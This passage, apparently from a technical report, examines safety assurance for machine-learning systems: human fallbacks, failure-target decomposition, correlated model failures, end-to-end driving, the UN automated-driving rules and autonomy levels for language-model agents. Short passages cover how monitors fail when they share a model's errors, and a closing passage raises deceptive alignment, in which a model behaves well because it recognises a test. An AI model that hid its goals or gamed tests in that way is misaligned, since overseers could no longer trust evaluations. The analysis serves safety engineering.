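Better displays may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors consulted ChatGPT on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The traffic light acts as a run-time monitor, and it would mislead the doctor whenever the three models made the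 same mistake as ChatGPT.

### What may a standard assume about a human fallback?

Standards that name a person as the fallback treat that person as a safety measure, and the intensive care experiment allows a rough comparison of that measure's reliability with the integrity levels. The doctors let through 17% of the unsafe recommendations, or 8% if asking for senior help counts as stopping them. The limit for SIL 1 is 10%. Given the sample size, the true value of the 8% figure could be from about 2% to 14%. Skilled people therefore came close to SIL 1 under good conditions and with obvious errors, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Without evidence from the task in question, a standard can't safely rely on a person to reach SIL 1.

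It also can't assume that the person's errors are independent of the machine's. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) ran 260 consultations with 13 family doctors and simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors' first diagnoses agreed with it if they could see it, and 38.8% agreed if they couldn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the 38.8% agreement suggests that hard cases mislead people and models in the same way. The cases were deliberately difficult, so the overlap may be smaller in ordinary practice.

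The relevant takeover time is that of the slower drivers. A carmaker that rates a hazard C2 for controllability under ISO 26262 claims that at least 90% of drivers could avoid the harm. An average takeover time of 2.72 seconds can't support that claim, because it doesn't show how long the slowest tenth need. The several seconds that SAE expects a Level 3 car to allow for takeover are enough for a typical driver, but not for everyone in the studies.

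Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need to take over, then add a buffer. This makes sense because a drowsy driver needs more time than an alert one. But judging a driver's readiness from a camera image is another perception task that nobody can fully specify, and an optimistic prediction would leave the least prepared drivers too little time.

A standard can reasonably accept a person as the fallback if the developer shows, with people like the expected users, that they:

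- notice the problem or the request in time, including the slowest of them;
- have some source of information other than the model's output;
- have the authority to act and know what to do;
- practise often enough to keep the skill.

An assurance case can treat each of these conditions as a claim that needs evidence, as it would for a mechanical part. The hydrogen operators described earlier would struggle to meet the second condition, but the independent shutdown makes that tolerable. A carmaker that can't meet the first condition for its slowest drivers has to build a car that reaches a safe stop by itself, which makes it a Level 4 car.

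## Does the safety of the parts add up to the safety of the whole?

Once every task has a performer, engineers turn the system's safety requirement into requirements on the tasks, collect evidence for each requirement, and argue that the system is safe if all the requirements hold. This conclusion can be wrong even if all the evidence is sound. A safety requirement may lose part of its meaning when engineers translate it into a requirement on the model, and failures they treat as independent may have the same cause.

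### From a pedestrian crossing to pixels

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for the learned part of this argument. AMLAS comes from the University of York and takes an ML component through six stages, from defining its role in the system to deploying it. Each stage adds a piece to the assurance case. In one example, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing, and the requirement becomes more specific step by step:

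1. The system must identify pedestrians at the crossing.
2. When the car is 50 metres away, the object detection component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct positions. Any technology could do this job.
3. The model draws a box around each pedestrian. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the whole person.
4. The model must locate its target to within 5 pixels in every image and identify anyone in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 93%. It must do this in all the lighting the car will meet, and whatever the person's pose.

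These requirements lead to requirements on the data. Developers might need images from a camera mounted as it will be on the car, taken in sunlight, under cloud, with headlights on rural roads and under street lamps. They also have to tell the people who label the images which point counts as a pedestrian's position, such as the point closest to the road. They use two data sets during development and keep a third for verification. The results on the third set provide the main evidence that the model meets the fourth requirement. If there is a time limit, developers also have to test the complete component, because the model's speed depends on the computer that runs it.

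Each step can leave out something that matters for safety. The third requirement sets no minimum size for the box, so a box around one of the pedestrian's legs would meet it. The example also doesn't derive the 93% from a tolerable number of accidents, and the simulated braking car has the same limitation. An accuracy figure counts all errors equally, but Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30.

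Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) warn in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* that fixed thresholds for a component can give a "false sense of confidence" about the system. They use a driverless regional train as their example, and want safety, AI and railway experts to judge the evidence together and record why it is good enough.

AMLAS has a more direct check, in which engineers can simulate a system whose ML component meets its requirements and see what happens. For example, simulating a detector that misses exactly 7% of pedestrians would soon show whether detecting 93% is enough. But AMLAS explicitly assumes that the requirements given to the component are right, and leaves it to the system's engineers to justify them.

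### Dividing a failure target

The following example is illustrative, with invented figures. A carmaker accepts one missed braking in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The car meets a pedestrian for whom it has to brake once in 100 hours, so

allowed failures per encounter = 10⁻⁷ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

Perception consists of four tasks: classifying the object as a pedestrian, locating it, doing both in time, and tracking it from image to image. In this example, everything after perception works perfectly, but the car doesn't brake if any of the four tasks fails. Splitting the allowed failure rate equally gives each task 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per encounter. By the formula given earlier for failure-free trials, showing with 95% confidence that a task meets this limit takes about 1.2 million independent trials, or 120 million hours of ordinary driving.

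Testing the four tasks together against the 10⁻⁵ target would take only 300,000 trials. Dividing a target among tasks that must all succeed therefore makes it harder to prove that the system meets the target, though it helps engineers find which task is failing. Engineers can add up the four shares without assuming that the tasks fail independently, because the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of the separate chances.

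Redundancy is what reduces the testing. Suppose the car has two complete channels, one using a camera and one using radar, and misses the pedestrian only if both fail. If each channel fails in 3 encounters out of 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail with a probability of

0.003 × 0.003 = 9 × 10⁻⁶

This just meets the target, and each channel needs only about 1,000 failure-free trials. Now suppose that 10% of each channel's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. The result becomes

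0.1 × 0.003 + (0.9 × 0.003)² ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴

The car now misses the target by a factor of 30. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so improving either channel in other respects would hardly help.

### One perception task out of four

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) applied the whole procedure to a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and power cables. They first looked for hazards using a set of guide words, asking, for example, what would happen if a value passed from object detection to path planning were late, wrong or missing. They then linked causes to consequences in fault trees. In one, a misclassified object leads through several steps to the robot coming too close to the equipment it is inspecting.

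Engineers can use a fault tree in two directions. They can enter failure rates for the parts and calculate the rate for the system, or they can start from a tolerable rate for the system and try combinations of rates for the parts until they find a practical one. Dong and colleagues suggest basing the system's target on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but warn that there may be too little data on it to set a firm number.

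At the bottom of the tree, they divide object detection into the same four tasks as the example above. They develop the argument only for classification and leave locating, timing and tracking for future work. Their measure is the probability that the model misclassifies the next random input. To estimate it, they test small variations of known images and give more weight to the kinds of input the system is likely to receive.

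On standard test images, even the estimates for models trained to withstand small disturbances were far above the illustrative 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, at about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ for handwritten digits and about 10% for small colour photographs. A model for a real robot would have a narrower job than sorting photographs, but probably a harder one than reading clean digits.

Dong and colleagues think the same approach would work for the other three tasks, once engineers have a suitable measure for each. It may work for each task alone, but the tasks also affect each other. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the software kept reclassifying her and, each time, ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. Separate error rates for classification and tracking wouldn't have revealed this interaction.

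Requirements on a single model can also conflict. AMLAS has separate claims for a model's performance and its robustness, but the same learned parameters have to satisfy both. When Dong and colleagues trained a ground robot's sign detector to be more robust, its average precision on test images fell from 0.99 to 0.80 overall, and to 0.52 for one-way signs.

### Who breaks the target down?

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They object that ISO/PAS 8800, the road specification on AI, assumes engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. That breakdown should happen under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. But ISO 26262 calls for engineers to remove every error they find,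 which they can't do in perception, and ISO 21448 calls for the breakdown without explaining how to do it.

The gap matters less at Level 2 because the driver is a fallback. A simple limiter can prevent violent steering, and the driver can correct gentler mistakes. A lane-keeping system might then be allowed one failure in 1,000 hours, a rate its maker can check in road tests. At Level 3, the driver may be looking elsewhere, so perception has to be much more reliable.

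Werling and colleagues start from the vehicle and work down. Their figures are also illustrative. In one scenario, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane, and the automated car has to notice the obstruction and brake. This happens once in 50 hours. Without braking, a collision is certain and one in ten is fatal. If the scenario may cause at most 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour, then

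allowed failures per encounter = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

Demonstrating this directly would take about 2 million successful trials, too many to stage on a test track. The design therefore has three channels, using a camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The car makes an emergency stop if at least two of them signal for one. This also protects against ghost braking, because a false alarm in one channel isn't enough to stop the car. If there were only two channels and either could trigger the brakes, every false alarm would stop the car.

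Suppose the three channels miss the obstruction 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 trials. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as

(failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

so a channel with no observed failures still gets a small probability, about 1 in 1,000. If the channels are independent, the chance that at least two fail is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the combined system as a black box would take about 100,000 failure-free trials to reach the same estimate, so redundancy reduces the testing by a factor of 100. The estimate is still 22 times too high for the blocked lane, but it would fall if the channels performed better in a longer test.

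The three channels also seem to share an estimate of where the lane is, which they need to tell whether the obstruction is in the car's way. Sharing can be safe. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proves that a safety layer can use a learned layer's outputs and keep its guarantee, provided those outputs come from functions that fail independently of the function the safety layer protects. In the BMW example, the lane estimate uses a camera, maps and satellite positioning. If low sun blinded the camera, that could disable one channel and degrade information the other two need. Werling and colleagues leave errors in the lane estimate out of the example for simplicity.

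### Two Bs for a D

In ASIL decomposition, a method in ISO 26262, engineers replace one requirement with two, assign them to different redundant parts, and develop each part at a lower integrity level. For example, two parts at ASIL B can replace one at ASIL D, and a part at A with one at B can replace one at C (Lohn, 2020, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*).

This makes sense if a design mistake in one part can no longer cause the accident by itself. The two parts must therefore be independent, just as a monitor must be independent of the component it checks. Two copies of the same program are not independent, because both contain the same mistakes.

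ISO 26262 also requires each part to meet the original safety requirement by itself. If the requirement is to avoid hitting an obstruction, a camera channel that misses one obstruction in 500 doesn't meet it, however good the other two channels are. Werling and colleagues therefore conclude that all three channels must keep the original level, which is ASIL B in their example.

On this reading, almost no learned perception channel can use ASIL decomposition, and Morikawa and Matsubara know of no other accepted way to lower the ASIL. A carmaker can therefore count the benefit of redundancy in its risk calculation but can't use it to justify less rigorous development. This restriction seems a sensible precaution while the independence of learned models is so hard to show.

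### Do different models make different mistakes?

Two models may share training images, labels, software tools or an earlier model that both were adapted from. Even if they share none of these, they process the same scene. Werling and colleagues train their channels on separate data sets and use different sensors, but still expect some common failures. For example, radar and lidar software can both have difficulty separating a stationary object from the background.

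The problem is older than machine learning. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of the same program and found that the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites this result and Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee's usual explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone.

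Hard inputs can defeat redundancy even when nothing connects the channels. Suppose that 1% of encounters are hard, perhaps because the pedestrian is partly behind a parked van. Each channel fails in 30% of the hard encounters and never in the others. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.3, or 3 in 1,000, as in the earlier example. But both channels fail in

0.01 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 × 10⁻⁴

of encounters, which is 90 times the target. This happens although, within any one hard encounter, the failure of one channel doesn't make the other more likely to fail.

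Measured correlations between failures differ widely, on a scale from 0 (failures are unrelated) to 1 (they always occur together). *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found a correlation of 0.92 between language-model agents that used the same model, and advises engineers not to multiply the reliabilities of such agents. Substituting a different model lowered the correlation in all six comparisons. Choosing a substitute from a different company made no consistent difference, but the evaluation included only one substitute from the same company and one from another.

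*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.298 between the failures of different steps in a modular security agent. If two steps each fail 5% of the time, this correlation makes both failing in the same run 6.7 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent. It also makes it 15% less likely that at least one step fails, because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs. Shared causes of failure therefore make redundant channels less reliable, but can make a chain of tasks that must all succeed more reliable.

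*Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) reports the most encouraging result, from classifiers trained on separate data and using different features. Their error correlation was around 0.01, on a scale where classifiers with 60% accuracy would score 0.24 if they always failed together. This is equivalent to a standard correlation coefficient of roughly 0.04.

The table applies these values to the two illustrative channels, each of which fails in 3 encounters out of 1,000:

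| Correlation | Where the value comes from | Chance that both channels fail | Compared with the target of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assumed independence | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | Meets it |
| 0.04 | *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 13 times too high |
| 0.298 | *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 90 times too high |
| 0.92 | *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* | 2.8 × 10⁻³ | About 280 times too high |

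None of these values comes from a camera and a radar detecting pedestrians, and correlations among frequent errors may not carry over to rare ones. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), which measured correlated errors directly, limits its conclusions to the models and data it examined and leaves theoretical bounds to future work. Still, the channels in the example would need a correlation below about 0.0003, and every value measured here is far higher. Two models trained on similar data shouldn't count as independent without strong evidence.

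To show by testing that both channels fail together in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters, engineers need about 300,000 joint trials, which redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary. They need fewer trials if they know what makes an encounter hard. For example, a few dozen staged encounters with pedestrians behind vans would expose a 30% failure rate. Werling and colleagues use this idea when they estimate each channel's performance separately for stationary objects. They also include influences such as speed and weather in a joint model, so that the same rain can both shorten the detection distance and reduce the tyres' grip. The method depends on engineers identifying the influences that matter.

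*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that a person should be less likely than a second model to repeat a model's mistakes, because people and models learn so differently. For instance, images altered to fool classifiers mislead people only under severe time pressure, and even then less often than they mislead classifiers. This supports human review of software or medical scans more than human backup in a car, where the driver may have only a second or two to react.

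### Accidents in which every part works

A deeper objection, from systems theory, is that safety depends on how the parts control and inform each other, so an accident can happen even when every part meets its requirement. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a standard example. According to investigators, the most likely cause was that the software treated a brief false signal from the unfolding landing legs as touchdown and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors could behave this way, but the software requirements didn't describe this behaviour.

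Dividing the review between teams can hide similar problems. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a US defence paper, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a safety board that confirms a robot's mechanical reliability and a security team that checks for familiar software weaknesses. The robot passes both reviews, but neither considers whether a deliberately altered camera image could make it move dangerously.

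Leveson, who later worked at MIT, developed a hazard analysis called STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) to look for such interactions. It has four steps:

1. Decide which losses the system must avoid, and which hazardous states could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller gets.
3. For every control action, ask whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, to take it, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
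4. Work out what could lead to each dangerous case, including a controller's false belief about the situation and a correct command that has no effect.

For automatic braking, the third step includes asking what happens if braking stops too soon. Suppose the car releases the brakes when the driver presses the accelerator, so that the driver can overrule a false alarm. The car brakes hard for a pedestrian. The startled driver slides forward and accidentally presses the accelerator, which releases the brakes. The network detected the pedestrian, the program sent the signal in time, and the override worked as specified. Because no component failed, a list of component failures would probably not include this accident.

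The analysis leads to a new requirement, for example that the car must ignore a sudden press of the accelerator just after emergency braking starts. An engineer who looked at only the driver, the pedal or the braking program could easily overlook this requirement, because it involves all three.

STPA can show that the startled driver is a danger, but it doesn't calculate probabilities, so it can't show whether this would happen once in a thousand emergency stops or once in a million. It also relies on analysts to imagine the scenarios, and even a complete list of them wouldn't show that the neural network finds pedestrians reliably enough.

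### The case for decomposition

Defenders of decomposition argue that the alternative is impractical. Werling and colleagues warn that if engineers build the vehicle first and measure only its overall failure rate on the road, they need a large fleet and many years of driving to show that it is safe. They call this the "Approval Trap" and see redundant components, tested separately, as the practical way out.

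They also reply that decomposition doesn't have to ignore interactions. Under AMLAS, engineers are to analyse the model's outputs for new failure modes and report them to the people assessing the whole system, who may then change the requirements. Werling and colleagues put the parts back together in a simulation that draws thousands of combinations of speed, position, sensor error and braking error, and calculates the resulting injuries.

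In the blocked-lane example, the simulation predicted severe or fatal injuries at a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than seven times the upper limit, which was set at the human rate for all scenarios together. Speed was the main reason, because at higher speeds all three channels detected the obstruction later and the car needed more room to stop. More accurate brake control would barely have helped. Reacting sooner to each sensor reading would have caused more false braking, and a lower top speed would have made the system much less useful. The engineers instead limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, because congestion there pushed other vehicles into the car's path.

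This answers a good part of the objection. The danger came from an interaction between speed, perception and braking, and the simulation revealed it without a crash. The solution was a new rule for the whole car, which nobody would have found by assigning each sensor a stricter error rate. But the simulation could reveal the interaction only because the model already included speed, detection distance and braking. It wouldn't include the startled driver's foot unless someone had thought to add it.

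The two methods therefore work best in sequence. STPA can identify interactions to simulate, and the simulation can estimate how much they matter. For dangers that neither method predicts, Werling and colleagues monitor the cars in use and compare their behaviour with the model. If the behaviour doesn't match the model, BMW can temporarily switch the system off on particular stretches of road.

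## What if one model performs the whole application?

Engineers can share a safety target among tasks only if separate parts perform those tasks. In an end-to-end driving system, a single neural network turns sensor data into a planned path, or directly into steering and braking commands. General-purpose models and the agents built on them are also hard to divide, because nobody fixes their tasks in advance.

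### What end-to-end driving gives up

In a conventional automated car, perception software finds objects and estimates how they are moving, planning software picks a path, and control software converts the path into commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that engineers can debug, improve and replace these parts separately. An end-to-end network is trained as a whole, so when its path is worse than the one the developers wanted, training adjusts parameters throughout the network, including those that process the camera image.

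Developers have good reasons to use one model for the whole application. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes the connections between modules as a major weakness of conventional systems, because they are hard to build and maintain. These connections can also lose information. For example, a list of labelled boxes doesn't show that a pedestrian is looking at her phone. The Uber car in Tempe ignored a woman's earlier positions each time its software reclassified her.

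The drawback is that many safety requirements no longer apply to anything. The simulated braking car had to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, which engineers could check against its list of detections. An end-to-end network doesn't need to produce such a list. If the car slows down beside a parked van with a child behind it, the car's path doesn't show whether the network detected the child or learned that drivers usually slow down there. The same problem affects requirements on prediction, such as that the car should predict that a cyclist will swerve around a pothole.

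Some of the classification schemes still work. An SAE level depends on the driver's role, so an end-to-end system can have one. Engineers can also assign an ASIL, because the hazard analysis starts from what the vehicle does. But they can't limit the strictest requirements to a few small parts, so the whole network has to meet them. TR 5469 would put a network that drives the car at usage level A1 and very probably in class III, which had no known suitable methods when the report was written.

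Retraining is a further difficulty, and it affects modular designs too, as Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*. Developers often adapt a general pretrained model to their task, which changes its parameters and makes earlier checks on it obsolete. In an end-to-end car, the same parameters handle all of the driving, so developers have to reassess all of it after each retraining.

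### Intermediate outputs and safety layers

One remedy is to have the network output its detections. *Synergistic Simplex* tested its safety layer with TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model that wasn't designed to connect to one. The model still provided obstacle detections, lane estimates, the car's speed and control commands. Engineers can set an error rate for these detections as they would for a separate detector.

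However, the path may not depend on the detections. A network could list a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path through her, or brake for her without listing her. A 99% detection rate is therefore useful evidence only if engineers also show that the path responds to what the network detects. They could add a pedestrian to a simulated scene and check that both the list and the path change. Some newer models also produce explanations of their driving in words, which may likewise not match the actual cause.

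A safety layer, which is separate software that can reject a path the network proposes, can limit the damage when the network is wrong. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that public evidence for end-to-end systems still consists mostly of benchmark results, with few formal guarantees, and predicts that practical systems will need mechanisms that monitor or constrain the learned planner.

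This layer has the limits of any monitor, described earlier. If it relies on the network's own list of obstacles, it will miss any pedestrian the network misses.

Such a layer divides the system into two parts, and engineers can give the layer its own requirement and test it separately. *Synergistic Simplex* leaves a full test of two-way communication to future work with modular systems, which accept constraints from a safety layer more readily than TransFuser++ does.

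### Dividing the argument instead of the network

A safety argument needs smaller claims even if the network has no separate parts. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles based on Assurance 2.0* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) divides the argument by the work people do. The team came from the University of Warwick and Wayve, a British company whose AV2.0 system uses a single network for all driving tasks.

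They divide AV2.0's development into requirements, testing and use on the road, and then into 15 stages such as test planning and incident handling. For each stage, they ask whether the people, tools, methods, materials and organisational setting are suitable, and how this was measured. That gives at least 150 smaller arguments. For example, the claim that the right people planned the tests rests on their CVs and a check of their qualifications and experience. The materials include the training data, which are scored for quality.

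An auditor can inspect all of this without understanding the network. But the published examples only list the kinds of evidence needed and contain no measurements of how AV2.0 drives. Qualified people could follow every step and still produce a car that fails to detect pedestrians. The argument rules this out only if the requirements are complete and correct. Chen and colleagues include that as a supporting claim, but it is probably the hardest one to prove for an end-to-end car.

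*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) divides the safety argument by situation. The paper studies SimLingo, a model that drives a simulated car using camera images and written instructions from the user. An instruction to reverse may be harmless in an empty car park but deadly if a child is behind the car. The paper therefore considers nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing, and argues for each that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. It needs both claims because a car that rejected every instruction would never reach its destination.

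This division suits the hazard because engineers can test each situation without knowing how the network works. But the situations are very broad, and "vehicle at an intersection" alone covers far more scenes than anyone could test. The safety case also applies only to a simulator. One of its goals is that SimLingo processes camera information properly, so perception is still one of the claims even though no separate component performs it.

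Driving many miles provides evidence about situations that nobody listed. US drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the formula for failure-free trials, a developer would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States had 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If they all ran the same software and each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover that distance in nine months, but developers usually update their software more often than that. Developers can get useful results much sooner from minor crashes, which are more common, but then they have to argue that fatal crashes will follow the same pattern.

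### The UN regulation on automated driving

The new international rules for driverless cars rely heavily on this kind of evidence. A UN forum on vehicle regulations approved them in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules don't cover driver assistance.

The forum approved two versions under separate treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that members voting under a 1958 agreement backed the rules unanimously. Under that agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the United States, China and Canada, voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to accept each other's approvals.

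The version under the 1958 agreement isn't yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's 62 members of draft Regulation No. 185, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. Blocking it would take 13 objections by the end of January 2027, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. In the United States, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the global draft before the vote, including on how it might relate to future domestic rules.

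A manufacturer has to show that its automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's legal summary *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer submits a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, and an approval authority or assessor reviews it. The rules don't prescribe fixed tests. The safety case has to cover the entire driving task, according to *ADS* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a plan to monitor the cars in use, and results from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

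Siddartha Khastgir, a Warwick researcher who worked on the AV2.0 safety case, calls this approach technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Manufacturers can choose an end-to-end or a modular design, but must meet the same safety standard either way.

Under guidance proposed on GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would explain how they determined what a competent and careful driver can do. They could use data on real drivers or define the behaviour they expect, and no single approach would be presumed better. A target based on crash statistics for all drivers would be too lenient unless the manufacturer corrected for drunk and distracted ones. So two manufacturers could meet the same standard with different safety targets, and a lot will depend on how well the authorities can judge their arguments.

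In October, the European Commission presented candidate amendments to the rules and an outlook for a second phase, which included further work on how testing should support a safety case (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, describes the regulations as a beginning and not as definitive validation of the technology.

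### Autonomy levels for language models and agents

A driverless car has one job, however its software is built, but a large language model can both summarise a contract and write test software. An agent, which uses a model to plan and carry out a series of actions, can also choose intermediate steps that nobody anticipated. For such systems, an applicant following EASA's method couldn't complete the list of high-level tasks, and engineers couldn't define an operating domain.

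Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, respond by classifying each use of a language model separately. Their scheme covers engineering work such as writing requirements. It has four autonomy levels inspired by SAE's:

| Level | What the language model does | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0, assisted | Improves what the user provides | The person |
| 1, guided | Suggests options that a person must approve | The person |
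| 2, supervised | Carries out defined tasks while a person monitors | The AI, under supervision |
| 3, fully automated | Decides and acts with no human oversight | The AI |

The user also rates the impact of a wrong output as low, medium or high. The two ratings together give a risk class. A tool that helps with documentation is minimal risk and needs only ordinary quality management. A tool that derives test cases is typically medium risk, so engineers must validate it before use. A highly autonomous model whose output directly affects control logic or verification results is high risk and needs extensive validation, a fallback and the possibility of human oversight.

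Otten and colleagues relate the scheme to ISO 26262, with impact corresponding to severity and autonomy to controllability. Exposure would be how often people use the model, but the scheme doesn't rate it, so a tool that engineers use once a year gets the same class as one they use a thousand times a day. Treating autonomy as controllability is also optimistic. Level 2 relies on the person monitoring the model to catch its mistakes, but the radiologists described earlier missed most of the misleading suggestions. Otten and colleagues propose the scheme as a first step.

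Srivastava and Sah measure automation with a number from 0 to 1 instead of discrete levels. They rate who makes the decision, how hard it is for people to override the system, and how slowly they would detect a failure, then take the highest rating as the system's automation level. Suppose an agent drafts payments that a clerk must approve, which gives 0.5 for the decision. If the company discovers wrong payments only at the end of the year, the detection rating might be 0.9, and the automation level would then be at least 0.9. This is a useful correction to scales that consider only who approves an action.

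The model connects this number to harm through the chance that a failure takes effect before anyone stops it. In principle, a company could measure that chance from its records. Srivastava and Sah have not done so, and their Knight Capital example shows how much depends on the assumptions. They rate the trading system's automation at 0.9, use the same 0.9 as the chance of harm after a failure, and assume a maximum loss of $500 million. They then calculate the chance of failure from the actual loss:

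440 / (0.9 × 500) ≈ 0.98

One bad day is not enough evidence that 98% of such software releases would fail. The paper argues that companies invest too little in oversight relative to improving their models, but in its example, better testing would reduce the expected loss to $45 million and better oversight only to $74 million. Both figures depend on assumed improvements. The formula helps organise an analysis, but it can't yet be used to set a safety target.

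*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a five-level autonomy scale for agents that run a company's computer systems. Separate software must authorise every action an agent takes alone, and the company must be able to audit and reverse it. The authorising software works like the safety cage described earlier, and it doesn't require anyone to predict the agent's tasks. It can guarantee that an action had permission, but the permission may have been a mistake. The book sets out ten hypotheses for later testing and reports no measurements.

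An agent can also cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) therefore assesses the whole sequence of actions, including how the agent uses tools and recovers from errors. It scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of eight dimensions, but some failures override the usual scoring. For example, if at least 20% of an agent's actions are unsafe, its safety score is 0 whatever its other results. That limit would be far too high for a safety function, since even SIL 1 allows at most one failure in ten demands. Raza and colleagues exclude robots and real-time control from the framework and have not yet validated it in practice.

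### Capability thresholds and integrity levels

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models classify them using capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards.

| | Capability threshold | Integrity level |
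|---|---|---|
| What it classifies | What a model could do or help someone do | How reliably a function must work |
| What it applies to | A model, across many possible uses | One safety function in one system |
| Main evidence | Tests for dangerous abilities | Failure rates, development records and tests |
| Effect of a higher class | Stronger safeguards | A stricter failure target and stricter development |

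Safety classification and capability thresholds can give opposite results for the same model. A small network that detects pedestrians is far below any capability threshold, but emergency braking may depend on it. A language model that can provide detailed information about viruses may be over a threshold even if it is currently used only to summarise meetings.

A threshold by itself doesn't set a failure rate for the safeguards, but an integrity level would. In an invented example, people make ten serious attempts an hour to get weapons advice from a model, and its safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts. That is one failure every 100 hours on average, or 10⁻² per hour. The least strict limit for SIL 1 is 10⁻⁵ per hour. Most of the safeguard's failures would cause no harm, because a weapon also takes materials and skill, but a developer who wanted to rely on those further obstacles would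 have to estimate how much protection they provide.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue more broadly for borrowing from safety engineering. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already refer to safety cases in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues object that research on safety cases for AI models concentrates on the decision to release a finished model, and that researchers often argue the model is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. To argue that an engine is safe, aircraft engineers use both test results and the record of design decisions that made a failure less likely. For a language model, the equivalent design decisions could include removing dangerous material from the training data.

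The safety engineers want developers to identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and keep the safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the model. They also warn against too much division, criticising a proposal for separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining because decisions at one stage affect the others.

The argument for a record of the whole development is persuasive, but the methods would be harder to transfer than the principles. Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with two hazards: a model helping someone with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to have the goals its developers intended. These hazards differ from mechanical wear. Someone who finds a way around a safeguard can use it again and tell others, so last month's failure rate may no longer apply. A deceptive model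 might behave well because it recognises a test, which would violate the assumption that tests resemble real use. The paper's case study builds on theoretical sketches and doesn't assess a real model.

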